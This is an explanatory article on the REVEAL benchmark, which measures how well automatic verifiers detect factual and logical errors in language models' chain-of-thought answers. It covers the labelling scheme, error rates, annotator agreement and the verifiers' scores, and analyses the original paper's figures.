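# REVEAL: how well automatic verifiers detect faulty steps in chain-of-thought reasoning

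## What does REVEAL ask a verifier to check?

REVEAL (Reasoning Verification Evaluation) is a benchmark for automatic systems that check the reasoning of language models. It contains 1,226 answers that three language models wrote to open-domain questions, which require facts about the world that the question does not supply. Human annotators judged the answers sentence by sentence, and a checking system is assessed by how closely its verdicts match theirs. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, which they presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

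### Chains of thought, verifiers and process supervision

A chain of thought (CoT) is the sequence of steps that a language model writes before or with its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models write such chains, and that the models then solved more arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. In REVEAL, each sentence of a chain counts as one step.

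A verifier is a system that judges whether a step or a whole chain is correct. In work on mathematics, the verifier is often a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the two terms as synonyms. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many candidate answers, or as the reward in further training of the answering model.

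Outcome supervision gives a reward model feedback on the final answer alone, while process supervision also gives feedback on the reasoning steps. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models of both kinds on MATH, a dataset of hard mathematics problems, using step labels they had paid people to write for the PRM. They then used each model to choose among many candidate solutions. The PRM picked correct solutions more often, succeeding on 78.2% of the test problems. Developers can now get step labels more cheaply. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers automatic labelling, as well as PRMs that write a critique before they rate a step.

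### What a check of the final answer misses

Most evaluations of reasoning check only the final answer, which is quick to grade, but a model can reach a right answer through a wrong step. About half of REVEAL's questions are yes/no questions, where random guessing is right half the time.

How often a model reaches a right answer through faulty reasoning depends a good deal on the model and the task. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains with correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. Uesato and colleagues measured this more systematically with a "trace error rate", the share of correctly answered problems in which the model made at least one reasoning mistake. They compared a model trained only on final answers with one trained to imitate human solutions. The first got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second 22.3%, but their trace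 error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The raters disagreed often enough that the plausible ranges for the two trace error rates overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their reason for measuring trace error still holds, because checking only the final answer misses faulty reasoning that leads to a right one.

Even strong models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve hard physics questions, and 24 of the 154 solutions with a correct answer contained a reasoning error. The lead author settled the labels of 16 of those 24, so the count rests largely on one person's judgement. Small models do far worse. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), between 50% and 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters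 had flawed reasoning, with the worst results on HotpotQA, a set of knowledge-heavy questions. Reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's own measure, and a different threshold would change that range. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, looked at chains with at least one step that the source text did not support, and found that 49.5% of them still reached the right answer. They had picked their test chains for difficulty, so the share among ordinary chains could be different.

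By early 2024 researchers had proposed many methods for verifying chains of thought, but had little data for testing them outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues had released the big step-labelled dataset, PRM800K, with their paper. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, all to problems from MATH, and they wrote that nobody knew how well their results would generalize beyond mathematics. Other collections had labels for closed-domain questions, where the needed facts come with the question. Jacovi and colleagues knew of no fully labelled benchmark for information-seeking questions. They say this is because step labels are expensive and annotators have trouble agreeing on them.

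Anyone who knows algebra can check a line of algebra without looking anything up, but checking the sentence "Jamison Crowder is a baseball player" requires a source. A benchmark for open-domain reasoning therefore needs a source to check against and a way to separate errors of fact from errors of inference. Most of REVEAL's design follows from these two needs.

### The formal task

Let *q* be a question and let *r* = *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be a chain of *n* steps, in which the model generated each step after, and in light of, the steps before it. The last step contains the final answer. Let *e* be the evidence, some text from outside the chain. A verifier *V* takes all three and returns a score for how correct *r* is as an answer to *q*:

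*V*(*q*, *r*, *e*) ∈ [0, 1]

Jacovi and colleagues call a reasoning chain correct if its facts are well grounded and its inferences are valid. They do not consider style, fluency or similar qualities.

REVEAL gives the verifier up to three Wikipedia paragraphs as evidence for each factual step, so the verifier does not have to find any. This makes the task narrower than journalistic fact-checking, because the verifier only has to determine how a step relates to the paragraphs provided. The models that wrote the chains never saw those paragraphs. As Pham and colleagues point out, the retrieval came afterwards, so a model could write a true step that the paragraphs do not support.

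A chain is correct only if every relevant step in it is correct, which is what "weakest link" in the paper's title refers to. Lightman and colleagues score mathematical solutions similarly. Their PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates, so a solution with five steps at 0.9 each scores only 0.59. The rule is strict, but a chain meant to justify an answer fails to do so if even one step is wrong.

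Jacovi and colleagues chose to label individual steps rather than whole chains because step labels show where a chain went wrong and what kind of error it was, and because anyone can still combine them into a verdict on the whole chain.

### The labelling protocol

Annotators answer questions about each step in a fixed order. They first judge whether the step is relevant, meaning that its information might help answer the question. An irrelevant step does not invalidate a chain, even if the step is false. For example, a chain about the population of Texas could still pass if it included a false remark about the state flag.

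The verifier next identifies the step's type. An attribution step introduces a fact that needs checking against an outside source. A logic step only draws an inference from the question or earlier steps. Some steps do both. The type determines which of the remaining checks apply.

For an attribution step, the annotator compares the step with one evidence paragraph at a time and chooses among four labels. The comparison is a form of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another text, the hypothesis, or contradicts it, or leaves it open. One of REVEAL's evidence paragraphs reports that Albany, Georgia, had 77,434 people at the 2010 census. That premise entails the hypothesis that Albany had fewer than 80,000 residents in 2010. It contradicts the hypothesis that Albany had more than 100,000 that year, and it leaves open whether the city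 is growing. REVEAL's labels are slightly finer than the usual NLI classes:

| REVEAL label | How the passage stands to the step | NLI class |
|---|---|---|
| Fully attributable | It supports everything in the step | Entailment |
| Partially attributable | It supports all the important information but not every detail | Left open |
| Contradictory | It conflicts with some of the step | Contradiction |
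| Unsupported | It lacks support for something important, without any conflict | Left open |

Only the first label counts as correct. A chain with an unsupported step fails even if the step is true, so "incorrect" in REVEAL sometimes means only that the available passages did not support the step.

For a logic step, the annotator decides whether the inference is correct. By the paper's definition, a logic step is correct if it can be inferred from the steps before it. The wording in the questionnaire is slightly weaker, namely whether the inference is "consistent with the previous steps". A step can be consistent with earlier steps without following from them. But the answer options use the phrase "correct inference", so most annotators probably read the question in the stricter sense.

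After a faulty inference, REVEAL treats the logic of later steps as undefined and gives it no correctness label. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in mathematical solutions, illustrates why such steps are hard to label. If a model finds *x* = 2 instead of *x* = 3 and then does flawless algebra with the 2, the later lines could reasonably be called either right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first bad step, while Uesato and colleagues mark that step and everything after it as incorrect. In REVEAL, the facts in later steps can still be checked, because an earlier error doesn't affect whether a passage supports them.

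A step of mixed type can combine a false fact with a good inference, or a true fact with a bad one, so the annotators judge the facts and the logic separately. When they judge the logic, they assume the outside facts are fully supported, and when they judge the facts, they assume the inferences are correct.

Jacovi and colleagues also split the work into two tasks, one covering relevance, type and logic across the whole chain, and the other covering attribution step by step. Different people could do the two tasks, because the authors had observed that checking attribution requires close reading of a paragraph, while checking logic requires looking for gaps in an argument.

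### Three chains

The paper illustrates the labels with several chains. Two come from the pilot rounds, which the authors left out of the final dataset, but they clearly show the two kinds of failure.

The first chain answers the question "Would a black widow have use for peaches?" The model wrote that a black widow is a spider, that peaches are a fruit, that a black widow would thus have use for peaches, and that the answer is yes. The first two steps are true. The third fails because the chain gives no reason why a spider could use a peach. Another step might have supplied one, for instance that ripe fruit attracts insects the spider could eat. Without such a step, the conclusion is consistent with the earlier steps but doesn't follow from them, so REVEAL records a logic error at step 3. The last step, "So the answer is yes", does follow from the third, but its logic gets no label because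 of the rule about faulty inferences.

In the second chain, the question is whether the sentence "Jamison Crowder changed direction in the backfield" is plausible. The model wrote that Crowder is a baseball player, that changing direction in the backfield is part of American football, and that the answer is therefore no. The conclusion follows from the steps, but Crowder plays American football, so the paper records an attribution error at step 1. Another chain in the same set says that Yoan Moncada is a baseball player, that beating the buzzer belongs to basketball, and that it is therefore not plausible that Moncada beat the buzzer. Every step of that chain is correct. Because the two arguments have the same form, a verifier has to check an outside source to tell which one contains the error.

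The Crowder example already uses the rule that annotators judge logic as if all the stated facts were true. Jacovi and colleagues explain the rule with a third example, about whether Texas or California has more people. The model's chain says Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, and so is the answer, but the step comparing the two numbers counts as logically correct because 39.53 is more than 39.24. If annotators also marked that step wrong, one false number would count as two errors, and the logic labels would partly measure the model's knowledge of geography.

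### Macro-F1

Verifiers hand back verdicts, and someone has to score them against the annotators' labels. Plain accuracy would flatter a lazy verifier, because most of REVEAL's logic steps are sound. Jacovi and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For any one class, precision is the share of the verifier's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the verifier finds. F1 combines the two:

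F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Two verifiers can have the same accuracy even if only one of them ever finds a mistake, but their macro-F1 scores can differ. If 80 of 100 logic steps are sound and 20 are faulty, a verifier that calls every step sound is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 on the sound class and 0 on the faulty class, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.44. A second verifier that flags ten steps as faulty, five of them correctly, is also 80% accurate, because it gets 75 sound steps and 5 faulty ones right. Its F1 is 0.88 on the sound class and 0.33 on the faulty class, where its precision is 0.5 and its recall 0.25, so its macro-F1 is 0.61. The paper multiplies these scores by 100, so it would list the second verifier's macro-F1 as 61.

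## How often were the steps faulty, and how reliable are the labels?

What a macro-F1 score on REVEAL means depends on which chains the annotators read and how well they agreed about them.

### Collecting and labelling the chains

Jacovi and colleagues took equal numbers of questions from four existing datasets. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that require unstated background knowledge, and Sports Understanding has questions about whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. MuSiQue has questions that link several facts from Wikipedia. They kept only those with two links, called 2-hop questions, because they found many of the longer ones unnatural and hard to understand. Fermi has estimation questions, such as how much water a school uses in a week, and its facts are hard to look up by design.

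Three models wrote the answers: Flan-PaLM-540B, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and the smaller, weaker Flan-UL2-20B. A quarter of the questions went to all three models, and each of the others went to only one. REVEAL split each answer into sentences and used another model to make each sentence stand alone, mainly by replacing pronouns with names.

REVEAL retrieved three paragraphs from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia for every attribution step. Two came from GTR, a search method that matches texts by meaning, and one from BM25, which matches them by shared words. Annotators stopped at the first paragraph that fully supported or contradicted the step.

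REVEAL had 13 English-speaking annotators. Five of them labelled each item in each of the two tasks and wrote a reason for every label. The authors filled gaps by supplying about 5% of the labels. Annotating a step took five to ten minutes. REVEAL-Eval, the main test set, has 704 questions, 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps, of which 1,979 are attribution steps and 1,250 are logic steps.

### Error rates

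Only 200 of the 1,002 chains were fully correct, and most of the others failed on facts. Annotators found 43.8% of attribution steps fully attributable and 38.6% unsupported, and the rest were partially attributable or contradictory. At least one step was not fully attributable in 77.3% of chains, and 18.5% of chains contained a logical error. Since 80% of chains failed in total, about 16% failed on both counts and fewer than 3% on logic alone. Checking only the logic, even perfectly, would have caught less than a quarter of the bad chains.

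The weakest-link rule accounts for much of the low total. A chain has about two attribution steps on average. If each has a 0.438 chance of full support, independently of the other, both pass with probability

0.438² ≈ 0.19

The actual share of chains with no attribution failure was 22.7%, close to the estimate that assumes independent steps. But the steps are probably not independent, because when a question is about an obscure subject, all its facts are hard to support. This clustering raises the share of chains with no failures. Variation in length also raises it, because having one factual step instead of two increases a chain's chance of having no failures by more than having three decreases it.

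The paper gives three figures for the share of logic steps that are correct: 87.5% in the text, 85% (1,063 of 1,250) in the dataset statistics, and a class balance of 80:20 in the results section. Jacovi and colleagues do not explain the differences. The 85% figure fits the other data best. Steps after a faulty inference get no logic label, so a chain can have at most one logic error. The dataset statistics imply 187 faulty steps, close to the 185 chains (18.5%) with a logic error. A figure of 87.5% would imply only about 156 faulty steps, too few for 185 chains.

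### How many unsupported steps were true?

An unsupported step can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps drawn at random, ten from each source dataset, and judged 21 true and 19 false.

In 13 of the 21 true cases, the retrieved evidence was relevant, but connecting it to the step took extra knowledge or reasoning. For example, to confirm that Deborah Estrin is a member of the Association for Computing Machinery, an annotator had to know that the "ACM" in the evidence is the same organisation. In six cases the evidence was irrelevant. In one of the remaining two, the evidence supported only half of a two-part claim. In the other, the search went wrong because the step referred to the basketball player Jaylen Brown only as "Brown".

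The authors estimate from this that imperfect retrieval caused roughly half of the unsupported cases. Their counts better support a weaker claim, that roughly half of the unsupported steps are true. Retrieval clearly failed in six or seven of the 40 cases, or about one in six. A better search might have found passages that directly state some of the other 13 true steps. But one of the true steps was "Pacifists do not support violence, including stoning", and few encyclopedia articles would say that explicitly. In cases like this, the strict standard for support explains the label at least as much as the search does.

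The count of false steps is uncertain too. The paper prints 20 of the 40 verdicts, and eight of those mark the step as factually incorrect. For three of the eight, the authors report only that they could not find evidence. One of these three steps gives the size of the average American yard as 8,000 square feet. A fourth verdict is wrong. The step put the volume of the oceans at 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, which is about right, but the authors misquote the figure as 1.3 × 10¹² and call it far too low. The sample therefore probably contains slightly fewer than 19 false steps.

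The sample still allows a rough estimate of how many of the factual steps were true:

- Full support: 43.8% of attribution steps, taken here as true.
- No support, but true: 21/40 of 38.6%, or about 20%.

Together these make 64%. The second share comes from a sample of only 40 steps, so its 95% interval is wide, and the total could be anywhere from 58% to 70%. Partially attributable steps, some of which are also true, might raise the total by up to about 7 points. The sample also gave each dataset equal weight, although unsupported steps are probably more common in Fermi.

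If about two thirds of the factual steps were true, perhaps a third of the chains were sound when judged by truth, compared with a fifth by REVEAL's standard. This again assumes that steps are independent. The models still made more factual mistakes than logical ones, but the gap was narrower than the "77% attribution errors vs. 18% logic errors" reported on Jacovi and colleagues' project page.

### How far the annotators agreed

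Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement among annotators and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Jacovi and colleagues report 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logic steps. Both are low by the common rule of thumb that agreement should be at least 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

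For logic steps, alpha is low partly because errors are rare. If 85% of individual verdicts are "correct", two verdicts picked at random will differ 25.5% of the time. An alpha of 0.46 then means that two annotators differ on about 14% of steps. The final label is also based on five annotators' verdicts, so it should be more reliable than any one of them.

Annotators reached higher agreement in a study by Pham and colleagues, where trained pairs judged whether each step was faithful to a source text. They scored 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two annotators. However, they had only two labels to choose between, which is easier, and could first reject unsuitable chains. Finding the exact faulty step is harder. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on where the first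 one was.

Jacovi and colleagues handled the worst disagreements by moving them to a separate set. If fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label for a step, the whole chain went to REVEAL-Open. This applied to 224 chains, or 18% of the total. The authors then went through the disputed steps and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common were:

| Cause of dispute | Attribution steps (199) | Logic steps (52) |
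|---|---|---|
| World knowledge or general inference | 26% | 15% |
| Boundary between labels | 24% | – |
| Specialized knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| Missing hedge on an approximate figure | 13% | – |
| Unclear reference or standard | 13% | 31% |
| Calculation or units | – | 42% |
| Faulty inference in an earlier step | under 1% | 29% |
| Relevance | – | 23% |

Annotators disagreed about how much world knowledge to assume. Some took for granted, for example, that a civil war happens within one country, while others wanted the passage to say so. They also disagreed about whether a passage gave partial support or none. Both kinds of dispute are about how strictly to read a passage, and the authors think clearer instructions would have prevented some of them. Disputes over calculations are different, because a calculator could give the right answer to most arithmetic.

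The three-vote rule filters logic steps less strictly than attribution steps. An attribution step has four possible labels, so five votes can split two, two and one. A logic step is either correct or incorrect, so five votes always produce a majority. It can be disputed only if some annotators didn't judge its logic, perhaps because they considered the step irrelevant. About 8% of attribution steps were disputed, but only 3% of logic steps, even though alpha was similar for both. REVEAL-Eval therefore probably contains a fair number of logic labels that were decided by three votes to two, and a verifier that contradicts one of these labels may be right.

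Verifiers are scored only on REVEAL-Eval. This is reasonable, since a disputed chain has no agreed label to score against, but it probably makes the scores higher than they would be on all the chains. A verifier that makes mistakes on ambiguous wording or unit conversions is tested on fewer of them. Longer chains are also more likely to be excluded, because one disputed step removes the whole chain.

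The selection also affects the error rates. The share of fully correct chains among all 1,226 could range from 16% to 35%, depending on how one settles the 224 disputed chains.

### Error rates in newer models

REVEAL's chains come from models from 2022 and 2023, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, made the most thorough recent check of factual steps. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, answer 2,000 short factual questions 100 times each without web search. They extracted the facts the model stated while reasoning, and a second copy of the model, with web search, checked each fact separately.

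Gekhman and colleagues used two question sets. On SimpleQA-Verified, chains with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, and chains with at least one false fact 26.4% of the time. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained between chains for the same question. The checker had instructions to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence, so some "false" facts may only be unsupported, although a manual check of 20 verdicts found no mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues do not report what share of chains contained a false fact, so their results cannot be used to update REVEAL's 77.3%.

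Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 physics solutions from newer models and found a false step in 107 (45%). The questions were very hard, which raises the rate, but the labelling was more lenient than REVEAL's because it did not count plausible claims without support as errors.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to REVEAL's. It extended MuSiQue questions to four hops, asked models each hop as a separate multiple-choice question, and gave them the right answers to the earlier hops. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 92% to 96% right on each of the first three hops and 78% to 80% on the fourth. These figures measure correct answers, so the closest figure in REVEAL is its estimate that 64% of steps were true. The comparison is loose because multiple choice makes guessing easier, but current models probably make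 fewer factual errors per step on questions like these than those in REVEAL did.

However, a low error rate per step can still leave many chains with an error. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, reports that about 90% of medical reasoning steps from most leading models agree with established knowledge. It also cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model made the right diagnosis 95% of the time, yet about 68% of its chains contained a clinically incorrect step. The 90% and 68% figures come from different work but are compatible, because a chain of eleven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being correct, has a 69% chance of at least one error. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right but only 4 of 72 whole solutions.

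In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers looked mainly for cognitive biases and lapses in process, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. They found errors in only 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of reasoning by 17 models, and they rarely found invented information. Error rates for individual models ranged from 1.7% to 26.7%.

The weakest-link rule may suit newer models less well. REVEAL's chains are three or four sentences long, and nearly every step was relevant to the answer. Reasoning models produce much longer chains that include abandoned ideas. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), most erroneous steps in such chains are not used to derive the final answer. A verifier would have to identify the steps the answer depends on before applying the rule to these chains.

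## How well did the 2024 verifiers detect faulty steps?

Jacovi and colleagues ran six verifiers on REVEAL-Eval. Most were good at checking a fact against a passage but worse at checking an inference. Three of the four language models that judged whole chains in a single prompt scored lower than a program that rejects every chain.

### The verifiers and their inputs

Flan-UL2, Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and PaLM-2-L were the four general language models among the verifiers. The first three had also generated REVEAL's chains, so some of the chains they judged were their own. The paper does not report whether they rated those chains more favorably. Each prompt contained up to eight solved examples from a pool of 13 that the authors had written for the task. Results vary with the choice of examples, so the authors averaged over five prompts.

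The fifth verifier, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, was much smaller than GPT-3 or Flan-PaLM. It was trained on five NLI datasets. One of them, FEVER, consists of claims to check against Wikipedia, which is close to the task in REVEAL. The sixth was FacTool, a fact-checking system built on GPT-3. FacTool normally searches for its own evidence, but here it used REVEAL's passages and was tested only on the attribution task.

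| Task | Input | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One evidence paragraph and the step, reworded to stand alone | Entailed or not (two classes); entailed, contradicted or not enough information (three classes) |
| Logic | The previous steps and the step | Correct, incorrect |
| Type | The question, the whole answer and the step | Attribution, logic, both |
| Relevance | The question, the whole answer and the step | Yes, no |
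| Whole chain | The evidence paragraphs, the question and the whole answer | Correct, incorrect |

The paper describes the logic task as judging a step from the question and the previous steps, but the prompt template in the appendix leaves out the question. If the template is complete, the verifiers had less information than the annotators did. In the chain about Jamison Crowder, for instance, nobody could tell whether "So the answer is no" follows without knowing the question. Some of the failures on logic may therefore come from the prompt.

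### Scores on single steps

The table gives each verifier's macro-F1. The last column gives the score a program would get by always choosing the most common label, calculated from the class balance in the paper.

| Task | Flan-UL2 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM-2-L | GPT-3 | FacTool | T5 | *Most common label* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, two classes | 65.2 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 81.4 | 71.1 | 88.4 | *43.2* |
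| Attribution, three classes | 50.4 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 51.3 | – | 55.0 | *27.5* |
| Logic | 59.4 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 59.4 | – | 47.3 | *44.4* |
| Type | 27.3 | 51.2 | 64.1 | 52.3 | – | – | *24.7* |

The small T5 model did best on two-class attribution, probably because it had been trained on this kind of task. Flan-UL2's reported score of 65.2 may be a misprint, since its two class scores in the appendix average 61.1. FacTool scored ten points lower than GPT-3, the model it is built on, so the components it adds did not help when the evidence was already provided.

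Scores fell when the verifiers also had to tell a contradiction from a lack of evidence. Only 6% of the step-passage pairs are contradictions, but they count for a third of the macro-F1 score. A verifier that never reported a contradiction could score at most about 65, even if it made no other mistakes. PaLM-2-L and Flan-PaLM scored above that, so they must have found some contradictions. GPT-3, Flan-UL2 and T5 could have found none, but the paper has no per-class scores to confirm this. T5 was at a disadvantage because it returns only one score, for whether the passage entails the step, and a low score could mean either of the other two labels.

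Jacovi and colleagues say that all models struggled to classify step type, but PaLM-2-L, which had the best score (64.1), may have been right about nearly all the steps. Only about 1% of steps are of the "both" type, yet that class counts for a third of the average. A verifier that classified every other step perfectly and never answered "both" would therefore score about 66.

On relevance, every model defaulted to the majority answer, "relevant." Annotators had given 98.6% of steps that label, so there were fewer than 50 irrelevant steps to detect.

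### What the logic scores hide

A macro-F1 of 59.4 on logic could come from many different patterns of mistakes. The class scores help to narrow them down. When there are only two classes, every wrong verdict counts against both of them, so the F1 of a class is

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *E*)

where *c* is the number of correct verdicts on that class and *E* is the total number of wrong verdicts. Given both F1 scores and the share of steps that are faulty, one can solve for the number of mistakes of each kind.

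GPT-3's F1 was 86.7 on sound steps and 32.2 on faulty ones. For every 100 steps, that works out to about 73 sound steps judged correctly, 5 faulty steps judged correctly and 22 steps judged wrongly. If 20 of the 100 steps were faulty, based on the class balance in the results section, GPT-3 caught about a quarter of the faulty steps. The last two columns of the table below give the same estimate for each verifier.

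| Verifier | F1, sound steps | F1, faulty steps | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 85.1 | 33.8 | 31% | 13% |
| Flan-PaLM | 90.2 | 47.1 | 37% | 5% |
| PaLM-2-L | 90.3 | 64.9 | 70% | 12% |
| GPT-3 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 26% | 9% |
| T5 | 57.6 | 37.1 | 75% | 57% |

The estimates depend heavily on the share of faulty steps, for which the paper gives inconsistent figures. If the share is 15%, which fits the rest of the data best, GPT-3 would have caught 35% of the faulty steps and PaLM-2-L 94%. The ranking of the verifiers stays the same.

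Jacovi and colleagues conclude that all the prompted models were biased towards calling a step logically correct, but PaLM-2-L's results don't support this. When 80% of steps were actually correct, PaLM-2-L called about 77% correct. GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM did show the bias, calling 87% and 89% correct. The paper's text also gives the models' F1 on faulty steps as roughly 33 to 47, which leaves out PaLM-2-L's 64.9. Jacovi and colleagues may have written that passage before they added PaLM-2-L.

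F1 on faulty steps is also low partly because faulty steps are rare. A program that randomly labeled one step in five as faulty would get an F1 of 80 on the sound steps and only 20 on the faulty ones. GPT-3's 32.2 on the faulty steps is only a little better.

T5 had the opposite problem and rejected more than half of the sound inferences. REVEAL attributes this to training on simple factual claims, which does not prepare a model for complex logical structures. The missing question may also have contributed. A few facts about spiders and peaches do not entail a sentence like "So the answer is yes" unless the reader knows what was asked, so a model trained to recognise strict entailment would be right to reject it.

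### Judging whole chains

The verifiers judged whole chains in two ways. In single-decision verification, the model received the question, the chain and the evidence and gave one verdict. In pipeline verification, the same model judged the relevance, type, attribution and logic of each step, and the chain failed if any step failed.

The annotators judged about 80% of chains incorrect, so a program that always answers "incorrect" gets an F1 of 89 on that class and 0 on correct chains, for a macro-F1 of 44.4. Flipping a coin for each chain would score about 45. In single-decision verification, only PaLM-2-L beat either baseline. The table shows each model's score and the estimated shares of sound and faulty chains it rejected. The estimates use the same method as those for logic steps and assume that 200 of the 1,002 chains are sound.

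| Verifier | Macro-F1, single decision | Macro-F1, pipeline | Sound chains rejected, single → pipeline | Faulty chains rejected, single → pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 42% → 67% | 41% → 77% |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 | 0% → 70% | 24% → 86% |
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 | 7% → 14% | 58% → 80% |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 5% → 35% | 21% → 84% |

These percentages are approximate, since the published scores are rounded and come from several prompts.

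A verifier can score below the trivial program and still be useful. GPT-3 had the lowest single-decision score because it accepted nearly everything, but about 94% of the chains it rejected were faulty. Flan-UL2 scored higher, but its verdicts were uninformative because it rejected sound and faulty chains at the same rate.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the leniency. The template gives the evidence, the question and the chain, then ends with "The answer is:", which the model has to complete with "Correct" or "Incorrect". This naturally reads as a request to judge the final answer. To do well, the model had to infer from a few examples that a chain with a right answer should still be marked "Incorrect" if the passages do not support one of its facts. The authors say they tried several templates to make the baselines as strong as possible, but they do not report how much the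 wording mattered.

### Why step verdicts helped, and what they cost

The pipeline applies REVEAL's own rule, so the model does not have to infer it. Each judgement is also simpler, because the model compares one sentence with one paragraph instead of searching several paragraphs for evidence for several claims. A model that tends to accept faulty steps also has more than one chance to flag an error.

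Suppose that a verifier makes three checks on each chain, catches a faulty step 60% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, and that these mistakes are independent. A chain with one faulty step gets through only if the verifier misses the fault and raises no false alarm on the other two steps:

0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32

If two of the three steps are faulty, the chance that the chain passes all three checks falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.14. Many faulty chains in REVEAL have more than one bad step, which makes them easier to catch. But a chain with no faults has only a 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 chance of passing. A false alarm rate of 10% per step therefore becomes 27% per chain, and it would be higher for longer chains.

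The pipeline raised the share of faulty chains that GPT-3 rejected from 21% to 84%, but it also raised the share of sound chains rejected from 5% to 35%. PaLM-2-L improved with a much smaller increase in rejected sound chains. For Flan-PaLM, the pipeline seems mainly to have made the verifier stricter. With single verdicts, Flan-PaLM rejected faulty chains 24 percentage points more often than sound ones, and with the pipeline this gap fell to 16 points. Its macro-F1 still rose by almost 19 points, because most chains in REVEAL are faulty and a stricter verifier is right more often.

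Whether the trade is worth making depends on the use. Someone who wants to keep only sound chains would care about the share of accepted chains that are sound. For PaLM-2-L, that share rose from about 35% with single decisions to 52% with the pipeline. Even the best verifier in the paper therefore accepted nearly as many faulty chains as sound ones by REVEAL's strict standard. Some of the chains counted as faulty, however, contain only true statements that the passages did not support.

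The whole-chain scores barely measure how well a verifier checks logic. Fewer than 3% of chains fail on logic alone, so a verifier that checked facts perfectly and ignored inference would score about 96. One that checked inference perfectly and ignored facts would score about 38, less than the program that rejects everything. GPT-3's pipeline reached 71.9 despite its weak logic because most bad chains also contained a factual step it could reject. Jacovi and colleagues did not try a pipeline that combined the strengths of different models, such as T5 for facts and PaLM-2-L for inferences.

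### Is checking inference a separate skill?

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the verifiers struggled more with logic than with facts, while the reverse was true of the models that wrote the chains. In the abstract, they also name logic and detecting contradictions as the verifiers' main weaknesses. All five verifiers that did both tasks scored lower on logic than on two-class attribution. The gap was 8 points for PaLM-2-L, 22 for GPT-3 and 41 for T5.

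It is not surprising that facts were harder than logic for the models writing the chains but easier for the verifiers, because the models had to recall facts from memory, whereas the verifiers were given the relevant passage. A verifier that had to find its own evidence would probably do worse on facts, and the contrast might shrink or disappear. The logic labels are also noisy because a three-to-two vote could decide them, which limits how high any verifier could score.

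The difficulty may also depend on the kind of inference. Language models detected unsound steps fairly well in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (2025), which uses a hand-labelled set of purely deductive chains. Chains like the one about the black widow are harder to judge because a verifier has to decide how much common knowledge an inference may take for granted.

In the preprint of *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for judging reasoning, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) plot each verifier's attribution score on REVEAL against its logic score and find only a weak correlation. They infer that skill at checking facts does not carry over to checking inference, and that using one model for both may give poor results. Some checking skills do seem to go together, though. In the results they plot for comparison from PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in mathematical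 reasoning, models that were good at noticing contradictions between steps were also good at noticing missing premises.

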